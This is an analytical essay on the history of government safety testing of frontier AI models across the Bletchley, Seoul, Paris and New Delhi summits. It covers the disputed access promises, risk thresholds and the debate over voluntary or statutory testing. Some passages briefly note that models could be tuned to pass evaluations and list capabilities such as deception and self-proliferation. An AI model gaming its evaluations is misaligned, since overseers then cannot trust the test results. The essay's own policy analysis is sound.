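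On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and UK AISI held a two-hour session on risk thresholds for frontier AI. The agenda, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), mentions the ministers' ambition from Seoul. Speakers included people from AI companies, the nuclear and aviation fields, and the EU's AI Office. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of the discussion, gives the American aviation standard as a model of precision, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Participants thought a similar figure would be hard to set for AI because the systems change constantly, have many uses and offer little data on past accidents. Others pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

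One of the questions still open at the end of the session was what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. The companies had answered this for themselves at Seoul, at least on paper, but the governments had not.

The closing statement of the Paris summit, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, mentions neither thresholds nor a roadmap for developing them. Transformer's *Leaked*, a news report from the week before the summit, found the same omissions in a draft dated 30 January. The signatories "note the voluntary commitments" from Bletchley and Seoul and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". China signed the statement, but the UK and the United States, which had both joined the Seoul plan to develop thresholds, did not.

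The plan seems to have faded without anyone formally abandoning it. In July 2025, five months after the proposals were due, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still described defining thresholds as a key next step for the summits. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues found that no one had published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) described the existing definitions as largely qualitative. Its example was "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. The ministers' wording at Seoul, about models that "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, has the same weakness.

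### Bletchley and Seoul compared

The Bletchley testing statement is mainly about governments testing models, or at least making sure someone outside the company does. The Seoul commitments are about companies governing themselves, and list outside tests as one of several things to consider. The difference would matter if an American company tested a new model in-house, found that it fell below all the company's risk thresholds, and released it without showing it to anyone else.

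This company could meet the Seoul commitments on thresholds and release, because it assessed the risks before deployment and can explain publicly that no outsider took part. It would be weakest on the external red-teaming in the preamble, which it could arrange after release. Under the Bletchley text published by the UK government, the American government would have fallen short, because it had recognised a role in seeing that external evaluations take place and none took place before release.

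A government institute could test a model thoroughly before release and report a serious danger, as the participants at Bletchley intended. Under commitment I, the company should then consider the result "as appropriate". If it disagreed and judged the risk to be below its own threshold, it could release the model without breaking the Seoul commitments.

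## Three readings of what was promised

Within six months of the Bletchley summit, people disagreed about what the companies had promised there. British ministers and officials said the companies had accepted government testing before release. Executives at Meta and Anthropic spoke as if the companies still had to decide whether, how and to which government they would give access. Critics outside government and industry thought a voluntary promise was the wrong tool, whatever the companies had meant by it. The dispute is mostly about Bletchley, since the Seoul commitments do not promise governments any access.

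### A real agreement

Sunak gave the official view in his speech at the end of the summit. He said that only the companies developing new models had tested their safety until then, and "that must change". In fact, the non-profit ARC Evals had also tested new models, but the British argument was about who should judge the risks on the public's behalf. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, later made that argument in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). She wanted a body "genuinely representing people" to make such decisions, and saw governments as the only legitimate candidate.

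In its press release, the UK government presented the agreement as a shift in responsibility, under which companies would no longer be the only ones deciding whether their models were safe. A week later, in a statement to Parliament, the government listed a "joint agreement" that frontier models would be tested for safety before and after their release. It also repeated its claim that companies had committed to allow testing before deployment. Ministers have to correct inaccurate statements to Parliament, so the department had more reason to be careful in this statement than in a press release.

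Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, made the claim most directly in February 2024, after the Financial Times reported that companies were urging his institute to speed up its tests. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) quotes his response on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A government spokesperson called access for such tests one of the "key agreements companies signed up to" at the summit.

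The companies' complaints support Hogarth's case. They wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. According to Gale, who relies on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources, they asked this after voluntarily agreeing to take part. A company that believed it had agreed to nothing would more likely have said so than asked for faster testing.

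There is also a reasonable case that the companies had accepted government testing in some form. TIME traced the promise to a meeting at Downing Street in May 2023, where Sunak persuaded Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to give his government access to their latest models before release. The companies then negotiated the wording he announced in June, "early or priority access". Their leaders or representatives came to Bletchley five months later, heard him announce a further agreement, and did not publicly contradict him. By February 2024 the government was saying testing had begun. In April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had decided not to release to the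 public.

The main objection is that neither silence nor later access shows what the companies promised in November 2023. A company can attend a summit, agree with the host's general aims, and let him describe the result generously. It can also give access later for other reasons, such as the June promise, a new arrangement, or the usefulness of the testers' advice.

Reporters noticed on the day how little Sunak had specified. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, wrote that Sunak had not explained how, "if at all", the new agreement differed from the June promise. He had also not said whether governments would receive a model's weights or only be able to query it through an interface. UKTN, in *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023), could not tell whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Inquirer,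 in *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*, described it more narrowly, as an agreement on the principle that models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. That is close to the published statement, and Sunak said in the speech that the partnership rested on "a series of principles".

Accounts also differ on which companies promised access. Sunak's June announcement, Kinnard's report and the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body that studies the social effects of AI) each give a different list, and Gale's list of companies that agreed to tests includes Meta but not Anthropic. Some of these lists may be incomplete rather than wrong. The differences matter most for Meta, which was not part of the June announcement. If Meta made no separate promise at Bletchley, it did not break one by withholding an unreleased model from Britain's AI Safety Institute.

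Defenders of the official view can reply that people often settle the details of an agreement after making it, and that what each side then does is decent evidence of how it understood the agreement. I think this argument is strongest for the three companies in the June announcement, since TIME reported that they had negotiated the wording. It is much weaker for the other companies at Bletchley.

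### Cooperation on the companies' terms

In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading companies had not given UK AISI their models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, argued to the site against a British right of access. He said that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute.

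His argument has merit, even though his company had just withheld a model. If Britain can ask for a model before release, so can the EU and the other nine countries in the Bletchley statement. Each could have its own tests, security rules and timetable, and the company would have to wait for the slowest. The number of possible testers has also grown. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries with newer institutes, and warns of a "patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes" if every government develops its own standards.

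The Bletchley text also supports Clegg's position. The statement published by the UK government leaves each country to ensure that outsiders test the models built there, and Meta builds its models mainly in the United States.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, pointed out in its newsletter that the United States had already agreed to collaborate with Britain on testing. Meta could therefore have worked with both governments without treating them as rivals. Clegg had said the American government should come first, but in April 2024 its institute had no agreement with any company and was not yet in a position to test Meta's next model. It signed its first two agreements that August, with OpenAI and Anthropic.

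One way to avoid duplicate tests across many jurisdictions is for one government to run the tests and share the results. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reports that UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, then passed its results to the American institute. The government that tests first therefore does not have to be the developer's home government, which in this case was the United States.

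Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic had recently released Claude 3 without giving the British institute time to test it first, and Clark said the company was still working out with the institute how to run such tests.

A month earlier, Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) had set out the difficulty at length. Tests that are easy to run but measure safety badly achieve little. Tests that measure it well but are hard to run favour large companies, because small ones cannot afford them. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew how to avoid both problems, and that the way to find out was to hold practice runs. It proposed two stages:

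1. Companies run fast, automated tests covering many risks, designed to raise false alarms rather than miss a danger.
2. If those tests find a possible problem, human experts examine the model more thoroughly.

Under this proposal, private evaluators and universities would do much of the testing, while governments would concentrate on a few national security tests that depend on classified knowledge. Countries could recognise one another's results. Anthropic also wrote that testing under its own safety framework was "insufficient" because it depended on a single company's decisions. The company expected outside testing to become a legal requirement for releasing models widely.

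TIME's account of the negotiations after June 2023 gives Clark some support. The British government first asked for the companies' model weights. The companies refused, since the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might demand them too. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately conceded that making it had been a mistake.

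If the model stayed on the company's computers, company staff could watch the tests and perhaps adjust the model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. They could ask for equally advanced help with a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. A company could therefore have sincerely agreed to "access" in June 2023 while still having a lot to negotiate.

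But technical difficulty explains a delay better than a refusal. According to the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind had given the same institute access before release, while the others had not. The center also reported in its newsletter that some people at the companies worried about intellectual property leaks and slower launches. These commercial concerns are understandable, but they would remain even if the technical problems were solved. By August 2024 Clark was "looking forward to" a test of Anthropic's next model by the American institute, so the practical obstacles were evidently temporary.

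### The search for a written commitment

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the commitments appeared to have "fallen through". When the newsletter appeared on an online forum, readers asked which commitments it meant. One suspected that journalists had gradually turned a vague statement into a firm promise by retelling it.

Another commenter collected the evidence, including a quotation from Sunak's speech, the British press release, and a news report that companies had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave. The commenter inferred that there had probably been a verbal or handshake agreement. On this reading, the companies had violated the agreement's spirit, but it would be wrong to say that they had broken specific written commitments. A third possibility was that the agreement was only the Bletchley session on safety testing, which produced no specific commitments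 from the companies. Someone replied that it would be odd for none of the companies to say so when journalists asked. The newsletter's editors later rewrote their opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

Participants in a separate online discussion looked for the "plan" that news reports kept mentioning without linking to. They found the chair's statement, which contained no promise by any named company to submit future models to UK AISI. Some had heard from people in AI policy, including some at the institute, that such promises existed, but nobody produced one.

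They also disagreed about whether the companies should have cleared this up. One side argued that the companies must have known what people in government believed, and that it would be bad faith to leave the belief uncorrected and later say they had never committed to anything. The other side replied that a company in the middle of negotiations has good reasons not to contradict a prime minister in public. This seems plausible, and it makes the companies' silence weaker evidence that they agreed.

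Forum comments show that motivated readers searched for a company's own written promise and could not find one, but they are not evidence of what people said in a closed meeting. TIME's later reporting on the May 2023 meeting suggests that the most sceptical commenters went too far, since at least three companies had agreed to something. That reporting describes the origin of the June promise, not the terms of a new one, so it does not show what, if anything, companies promised in November.

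### Too weak to rely on

The Ada Lovelace Institute was more concerned about the lack of power to enforce the pledges than about their exact wording. In May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, it argued that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism of voluntary testing drew on conversations with dozens of people working on AI evaluations. Under the voluntary arrangement, a company decides whether testers see a model. It usually lets them send the model questions but not examine the training data, which makes unexpected capabilities harder to find. The company can also change the model afterwards, so the test results may have little bearing on the version in the final product. The Institute called this a "bait-and-switch" risk. Testers who find something dangerous cannot block the release or attach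 conditions to it.

It compared the British arrangement for AI with the regulation of medicines. Drug companies have some input into the standards for clinical trials, but a regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale. The British arrangement was more like letting a drug company set the standards for its own trials, with a regulator that could not refuse approval.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to give UK AISI and other regulators the power to demand access to models, training data and documentation, and to block or withdraw products that appeared too unsafe. Britain could make this access a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people, ideally in line with the United States and the EU. This would be expensive, since established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and the companies might have to pay part of that through fees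 or levies.

The Center for AI Safety reached a similar conclusion by considering the companies' incentives. Each developer faces pressure to keep up with competitors, even if it believes that AI could be catastrophic, so a voluntary promise is most likely to fail when keeping it would delay an important launch. At Bletchley, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, complained to Perrigo about "complete industry capture" of the discussion. She also worried that if industry set the tone, new legislation would entrench the companies' interests.

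The Seoul summit did not satisfy critics of the voluntary approach. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit*, asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the reported problems with access. A spokesperson answered neither question, saying that the agreements "speak for themselves" and calling them a "historic first". Campaigners were still raising the issue in August 2025, when the activist group PauseAI UK published a letter about Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro (*60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*). A month later, Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw the companies' cooperation with testers as part of an attempt to avoid strict British and American rules.

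The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on frontier AI but objects to making UK AISI a regulator, because this would threaten its status as a "trusted, independent technical body". Companies might well be more guarded with testers who could block their products. To avoid this, UK AISI could test models while another body has the power to act on the results.

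But the voluntary arrangement also weakens the testers' independence. TIME found that British officials preferred to keep the companies friendly rather than antagonise them and risk losing access. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, said the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

The Ada Lovelace Institute's own findings pose a harder problem for its case that regulators should control market entry. It concluded that existing evaluations could not determine whether an AI product was safe in real conditions, partly because companies could train models to do well on them and partly because safety depends on how people use the product. A regulator relying on such tests could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. The institute argued that regulators in other industries can set standards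 because they control market entry, so the same power would help to improve AI tests.

In 2023, Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* recommended making outside red-teaming a precondition for releasing advanced systems, but only once good outside testers were available, since most of the expertise was inside the companies. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), Sunak said at the Bletchley summit that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws.

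Much of the disagreement is about timing. The case for legislating early is stronger for a duty to give testers access than for a power to block releases. Testers can learn from a model even if their methods are immature, and may need that experience to improve those methods, whereas a decision to block a model depends on the test being right.

### Broken, or too vague to break

A company cannot break a clause worded so loosely that any conduct would satisfy it. Critics often complain both that the companies broke their promise and that the promise was too vague to hold them to, but these complaints cannot both be true of the same clause.

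Both complaints can still be fair if they are about different promises, so it helps to take the promises separately.

| Promise | What is known of its terms | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023, by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | "Early or priority access" for research and safety purposes | Refusing all such access; giving it only after release is a borderline case |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | No clause on access | Nothing a company does about access |
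| Companies' promises at Bletchley, as Britain described them | To support independent testing of the next iteration of their models, and to allow testing before deployment | Refusing to allow a test of the next model before release, if the company had promised this |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | To publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Missing the deadline |

It is unclear whether the June promise of "early or priority" access required access before release. "Early" suggests that it did, which is how TIME understood it. "Priority" could mean only that the government would get access ahead of other users, even if the model was already on sale. A company that gave no access would have broken the promise on either reading, but one that gave the institute generous access on launch day could argue that it had kept it.

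The British descriptions of the Bletchley promises are specific enough to judge whether a company broke them, but it is unclear whether each company accepted those terms. A critic who accuses a company of breaking its Bletchley promise is therefore relying on Britain's account, because the chair's statement alone cannot support the accusation.

The commenter who said the companies had violated the "spirit" of an agreement made a more modest claim, which does not depend on a specific clause. People can reasonably be disappointed when a company encourages an expectation and then does not meet it. But this is a judgement about good faith, so it requires evidence of what the company knew and what expectations it encouraged.

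### Where the views divide

The views differ first on why a company would owe a government access. The official British view is that the companies owed Britain access because they had promised it. Clegg's argument gives priority to the government of the country where the company is based. The Ada Lovelace Institute would allow any country to demand access as a condition of selling there. If an American company that had made no promise to the British government wanted to sell a model in Britain, only the Institute's principle would entitle Britain to test the model before release, and Parliament would have to pass a law first.

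They also disagree on whether a promise changes what a company does when nobody can enforce it. Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to access that companies gave without any legal duty. Critics can answer that the companies might have given it anyway, to protect their reputation or discourage regulation. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) compared the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in 2024 to Britain's agreement of the year before, and said it remained to be seen whether the new agreements would be effective. The most useful cases would be those in which giving access put the company at a disadvantage, for example because a competitor was about to launch.

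Outsiders often cannot identify those cases. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), the junior technology minister, replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests. Secrecy may protect commercial and security information, but it also prevents the public from checking whether companies keep their promises.

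The remaining disagreement is about what happens once testers have access. In February 2024 the British spokesperson quoted by Gale said that if the institute found risks in a company's model, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". Sources close to the companies told the Financial Times that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a release. UK AISI wrote later that year that the companies were "ultimately responsible" for the safety of their models.

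The voluntary arrangement may achieve much of what critics want from a law if companies usually fix the problems testers find. If companies launch on schedule regardless, a legal right of access would not be enough either, and the case for a power to block releases becomes much stronger.

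## Why the summits settled on testing

Governments had alternatives to testing as the centrepiece of Bletchley, including proposals to license frontier developers, pause their work, make them report large training runs, and set up an international panel of scientists. No negotiating record is public, so any account of why governments chose testing is partly inference. The evidence consists of British summaries of the discussions, participants' recollections, and what governments did before and after.

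Five explanations seem plausible, and more than one of them can be true.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it mattered |
|---|---|
| Governments knew too little about the models to regulate them | Governments use what they learn from tests to write rules |
| Testing suited governments with different regulatory plans | A text that leaves each country's law alone and avoids disputed subjects |
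| Testing suited the host | Britain promotes it before the summit, and it fades when others host |
| Testing suited the companies | Companies support it, keep control of releases and resist anything stricter |
| The idea was ready | Worked-out proposals for testing before the summit, and less developed rivals |

### What became of the alternatives

On 1 November the participants split into eight roundtables, and the UK government published a short summary of each. Testing, evaluation or benchmarks come up in seven of the eight. The exception is the roundtable on what national policymakers should do, where one would most expect a rule about testing.

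**Licensing** would require a developer to get a government's permission before building or releasing certain models. It was on the agenda of that same roundtable, but the summary doesn't mention it. The participants may have discussed it without agreeing. They concluded that regulation can drive innovation, and gave product safety laws as an example. The "gates" before deployment that some participants suggested come close to a licence, but Britain put them off to later sessions. Neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts include a licensing requirement.

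A pause had been a public demand since March 2023, when an open letter called for six months without training any model larger than GPT-4. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, lists Ian Hogarth among the signatories. By that summer he was running the British taskforce. At Bletchley, the roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's Josephine Teo, considered restrictions on some frontier development or "potentially even a pause". Its participants added that this would depend on governments being able to stop "bad actors" from getting round it. Perrigo reported that Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, said he opposed a pause on the next generation of models but that the industry might have to consider one seriously within about five years. The closest the summits came to a pause was each company's promise at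 Seoul to stop work on its own model if it can't reduce the risk enough.

**Compute reporting** means telling a government about training runs that use very large amounts of computing power. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) counts it among the measures that help governments gather evidence. The United States introduced a version by itself three days before the testing session, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests. The summit did not extend the idea to other countries. The Commerce Department later proposed a detailed reporting rule, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* judged in February 2025, a month after the change of administration, that the rule might stall permanently.

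**An international scientific panel** won the widest support. Britain commissioned a "State of the Science" report from Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. Every country at the summit welcomed the report, according to the ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, and Bengio's team presented a first version at Seoul. The panel had the support of China and India as well as the countries in the testing statement. However, it only advises on a report and has no powers, so it falls short of the standing scientific body that some had hoped for.

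### Governments knew too little

Sunak gave this explanation himself in a speech at the Royal Society a week before the summit, asking how a government could "write laws that make sense for something that we don't yet fully understand". Matt Clifford, who led the British preparations for Bletchley, told TIME that governments had developed earlier technologies of comparable danger, such as nuclear weapons, and so could follow their progress from the inside, whereas private companies were building frontier AI. Governments had protocols for talking to one another, he said, but until 2023 "they didn't have that for OpenAI and Anthropic".

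Two of the Bletchley roundtables, on misuse and on international cooperation, concluded that everyone was at an early stage of understanding what frontier AI models could do. The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce had started with hardly any specialists. Testing was an obvious way to learn more, and a government that couldn't assess a model would have struggled to enforce a licence for it.

It is much less clear that governments had to learn before they could regulate. The United States imposed its reporting duty before its institute existed, and the EU passed its AI Act in March 2024, when the institutes had barely begun testing. Britain followed only the first half of Sunak's sequence. In February 2024 his government accepted that binding requirements would probably be needed eventually, and Labour won that July's election on a promise to introduce them for the handful of companies building the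 most powerful models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that no such law had passed by early 2026, more than two years after Bletchley. By then UK AISI had tested many models, so lack of knowledge had become a weaker reason for waiting. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may also have feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily go elsewhere.

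Test results may also be less useful to legislators than Sunak implied. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer hard biology questions and still be of little use to a novice trying to make a weapon. A government could therefore run tests for years and remain unsure where to set legal limits.

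The knowledge gap explains why governments wanted information about the models, but not why they relied on companies to volunteer it when the United States had just shown that a government could demand some of it.

### A measure that fitted three regulatory plans

The American, European and British governments arrived at Bletchley with different plans. The Americans had their new executive order. The European Parliament had added general-purpose AI to its draft of the AI Act in June, and negotiations over the final text continued. The British government had written in March that specific rules for foundation models would be "premature", and Sunak had just said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

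A joint licensing scheme would have forced Britain to legislate and the EU to agree with outsiders on a question it had not yet settled internally, while testing required neither. This is an inference, but the statement's wording fits it well, since governments are to see that external evaluations happen under their own "locally applicable legal frameworks". Perrigo reported that officials did not try to agree on enforceable rules. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, thought a binding text had never been likely. He described Bletchley as more of a conference than a summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*.

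Martin also thought the participants disagreed about what the problem was. Some feared human extinction, while others, including Meta's Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg, were fairly relaxed about the dangers. Martin placed himself in a middle group, the "securo-pragmatists", who saw separate, manageable problems such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Testing is acceptable to all three groups, because people who expect a catastrophe want the warning and those who think the fear is exaggerated can expect the tests to find little.

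They agreed less on whether developers should release models for anyone to download and modify, and the testing statement does not address the question. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Perrigo that the summit had not left enough room to find more consensus on it.

The need for common ground does not fully explain the choice of testing, because other measures were just as easy to accept. Every country present welcomed Bengio's report, while the testing statement names ten countries and the EU. If Britain had wanted the widest possible agreement, the report would have been the better measure to emphasize. The need for common ground better explains what the testing statement omits, such as legal duties.

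### What Britain gained

Britain was interested in testing before the Bletchley summit. Sunak announced both the summit and the companies' promise of early access in June 2023, five months before the meeting. One of the summit's five official objectives was to find areas for joint research, "including evaluating model capabilities". At the summit, the taskforce demonstrated the risks to participants.

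Testing was also something Britain could lead. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the country lacks the Americans' direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight. It could not license models that companies built in California, and a strict law might have discouraged those companies. On the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a reception at Google DeepMind that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. With a well-funded team of testers, Britain could take the dangers seriously while keeping to that message.

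A summit's host also needs results to announce. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, counted the testing agreement among several concrete results that had not been guaranteed beforehand.

According to *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023), some British officials had a larger ambition and hoped other countries would support the taskforce as the tester of new models from around the world. It doesn't name the officials, so the evidence is weak. If they did hope for this, Gina Raimondo disappointed them by using the summit to announce a separate American institute with its own testing rules. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, denied to Perrigo that the Americans had overshadowed the host, saying, "This isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing."

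When Sunak's government announced the £100 million taskforce in spring 2023, its stated aims were mainly "sovereign capabilities" and wider adoption of reliable models. The government turned it towards safety in June, at about the time it announced the summit, so an existing team of testers was not the reason Britain chose testing. Ministers probably decided in the spring to make AI safety a British speciality, and that decision led to both the testing taskforce and the summit.

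### What the companies gained

Testing required less of the companies than most of the alternatives. They already tested their own models, they had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would include outside testers, and the Bletchley statement left them free to release a model whatever the tests found.

The AI companies were also involved from the start. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued at their meeting with Sunak in May 2023 that Britain could lead an international summit on AI. But TIME reports that Sunak was already planning a summit and invited them to it. A House of Lords committee had proposed a London summit on AI ethics in 2018.

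Critics at the time called this industry capture, which can mean either that the companies kept the rules weak or that large companies welcome regulation because it keeps smaller rivals out. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute raised the second possibility, and Martin also described it. The outcome at Bletchley fits only the first, because companies that wanted to keep rivals out should have preferred licensing, which is expensive to comply with, to a voluntary test.

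Government testing also carried risks for the companies. It could delay a launch or expose secrets, and when Britain asked for model weights in the summer of 2023, they refused. At the roundtable on what developers should do, chaired by Donelan, participants agreed that company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace government standards and regulation. If the companies had written the Bletchley text alone, they would be unlikely to have said that governments should see to external evaluations. The Seoul commitments, which the companies issued in their own names, contain nothing so definite. This suggests that governments pushed for outside testing and that the companies' interests limited what governments could get.

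### An idea already in circulation

By the summer of 2023, AI policy papers had repeatedly proposed testing models, and ARC Evals had already tested some for OpenAI and Anthropic. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, published that year by Toby Shevlane and others, lists nine capabilities to test for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the list and notes that under many later proposals, whether a company may continue developing or deploying a model depends on its evaluation results.

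Before the summit, the British government published an overview of emerging safety practices, and seven companies responded with their own policies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) counts nine areas covered by these policies. The responses allowed ministers to present testing at Bletchley as an extension of what companies said they were doing.

Outside organisations also promoted testing. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, chaired the roundtable on international cooperation. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, published a week later, he wrote that Carnegie staff had worked with the UK behind the scenes and had "made the case" for an international commitment to test models before release. He also credited them with helping to sketch out the institute and the scientific panel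 (Cuéllar, 2023). Think tanks have an interest in claiming influence, and he doesn't say whom they persuaded, but his account is rare first-hand evidence that someone argued for this particular measure with the host.

But the rival ideas were ready too. The pause letter stated its demand in a sentence, and researchers had published proposals for regulating frontier models that summer. The tests themselves were much less developed than the idea of testing. At the scientists' roundtable, designing tests that could demonstrate safety to policymakers was still future work. Having the idea ready made it easy to write a statement quickly, but that can't explain why governments picked testing over other ideas that were equally easy to write down.

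### Why China joined only the Declaration

China was absent from the testing statement but did not reject testing. It endorsed the Declaration, which refers to safety testing in general terms. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI, whose participants concluded that developers must test new models "rigorously, in secure conditions".

Sunak took a political risk by inviting China. His predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to reconsider and work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). He replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Ritchie and colleagues found that his team believed an agreement without China would mean far less, but did not know whether China would accept the invitation.

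Reports conflict on whether China took part in the second day's talks. Sandle and colleagues wrote that China's representatives were not included. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China's science ministry said the next day that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting on 2 November. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) says he was in the closed meetings of government leaders. British ministers chaired several other discussions that day, on subjects such as priorities to 2028 and AI for good, so Wu could have attended one of those and still missed the session on testing.

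Britain never explained why China was missing from the list. When a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day, he did not answer directly, according to Reuters (2023), and a spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. The reasons can only be inferred:

- The testing statement covers national security and envisages governments sharing results. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips. It was unlikely to share a report on how a model could help someone attack a power grid.
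- Keeping China to the broad discussion let Sunak claim its support for the Declaration while reassuring critics in his party that the sensitive work stayed among allies.
- The Declaration cost China almost nothing. A testing arrangement might have led to requests for access to Chinese models, and there is no public sign that China asked to join.

The first reason seems the strongest, because the same division continued. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the summits as running on two tracks, a large one with China and a smaller one for allies of the United States. The distinction was easy to miss, and even Cuéllar, who attended the final closed session, wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had all signed the commitment on testing, although none of them had.

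### Testing at Paris and New Delhi

The later summits provide a rough check on these explanations. If the summits focused on testing mainly because of Britain, that focus should have ended once others set the agenda. But Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025, so the host and the American administration changed at almost the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

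France gave safety a smaller share of the programme, which had five workstreams on AI as a public good, the labour market, culture, trust and safety, and global governance. Three weeks is too short to plan such a programme, so the change probably owed more to French priorities than to Washington. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the informal format had let each host shape the focus, and that the first hosts had expertise in the safety of advanced AI that later hosts might lack. They wrote the memo before Paris, with input from organisers of the earlier summits.

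France's position on strict rules was mixed. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit, had supported a World AI Organisation that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, which was more than Britain had proposed at Bletchley. She also wanted a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest. But discussion at the summit was mostly about AI's benefits, according to Alexander Wilhelm of Purdue University, and this disappointed some civil society groups. The closing statement only took note of the earlier voluntary commitments.

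The testing promised at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 had a different purpose. Leading AI companies and Indian firms promised to strengthen testing and evaluation for under-represented languages and cultures, and to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems (Fortune, 2026). These promises were separate from the summit's declaration, which set out voluntary principles under seven headings, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). India had opened the event to 300,000 people, and participants writing for Brookings listed AI safety and testing among the themes of several sessions.

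A test of the second kind might show whether a medical chatbot gives worse answers in Tamil than in English. That matters a great deal to an Indian government, and the host had again chosen a form of testing that suited its own concerns. Such a test does not check whether an unreleased model could help with biological weapons, and the promise does not involve giving a government access before release.

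Both summits support the view that testing for dangerous capabilities was central at Bletchley because of Britain's priorities. They are evidence against the idea that testing was simply what all the governments could agree on, since a measure with such broad appeal should have survived a change of host more easily. It is hard to judge the companies' influence from them, because voluntary promises suited the companies at every summit.

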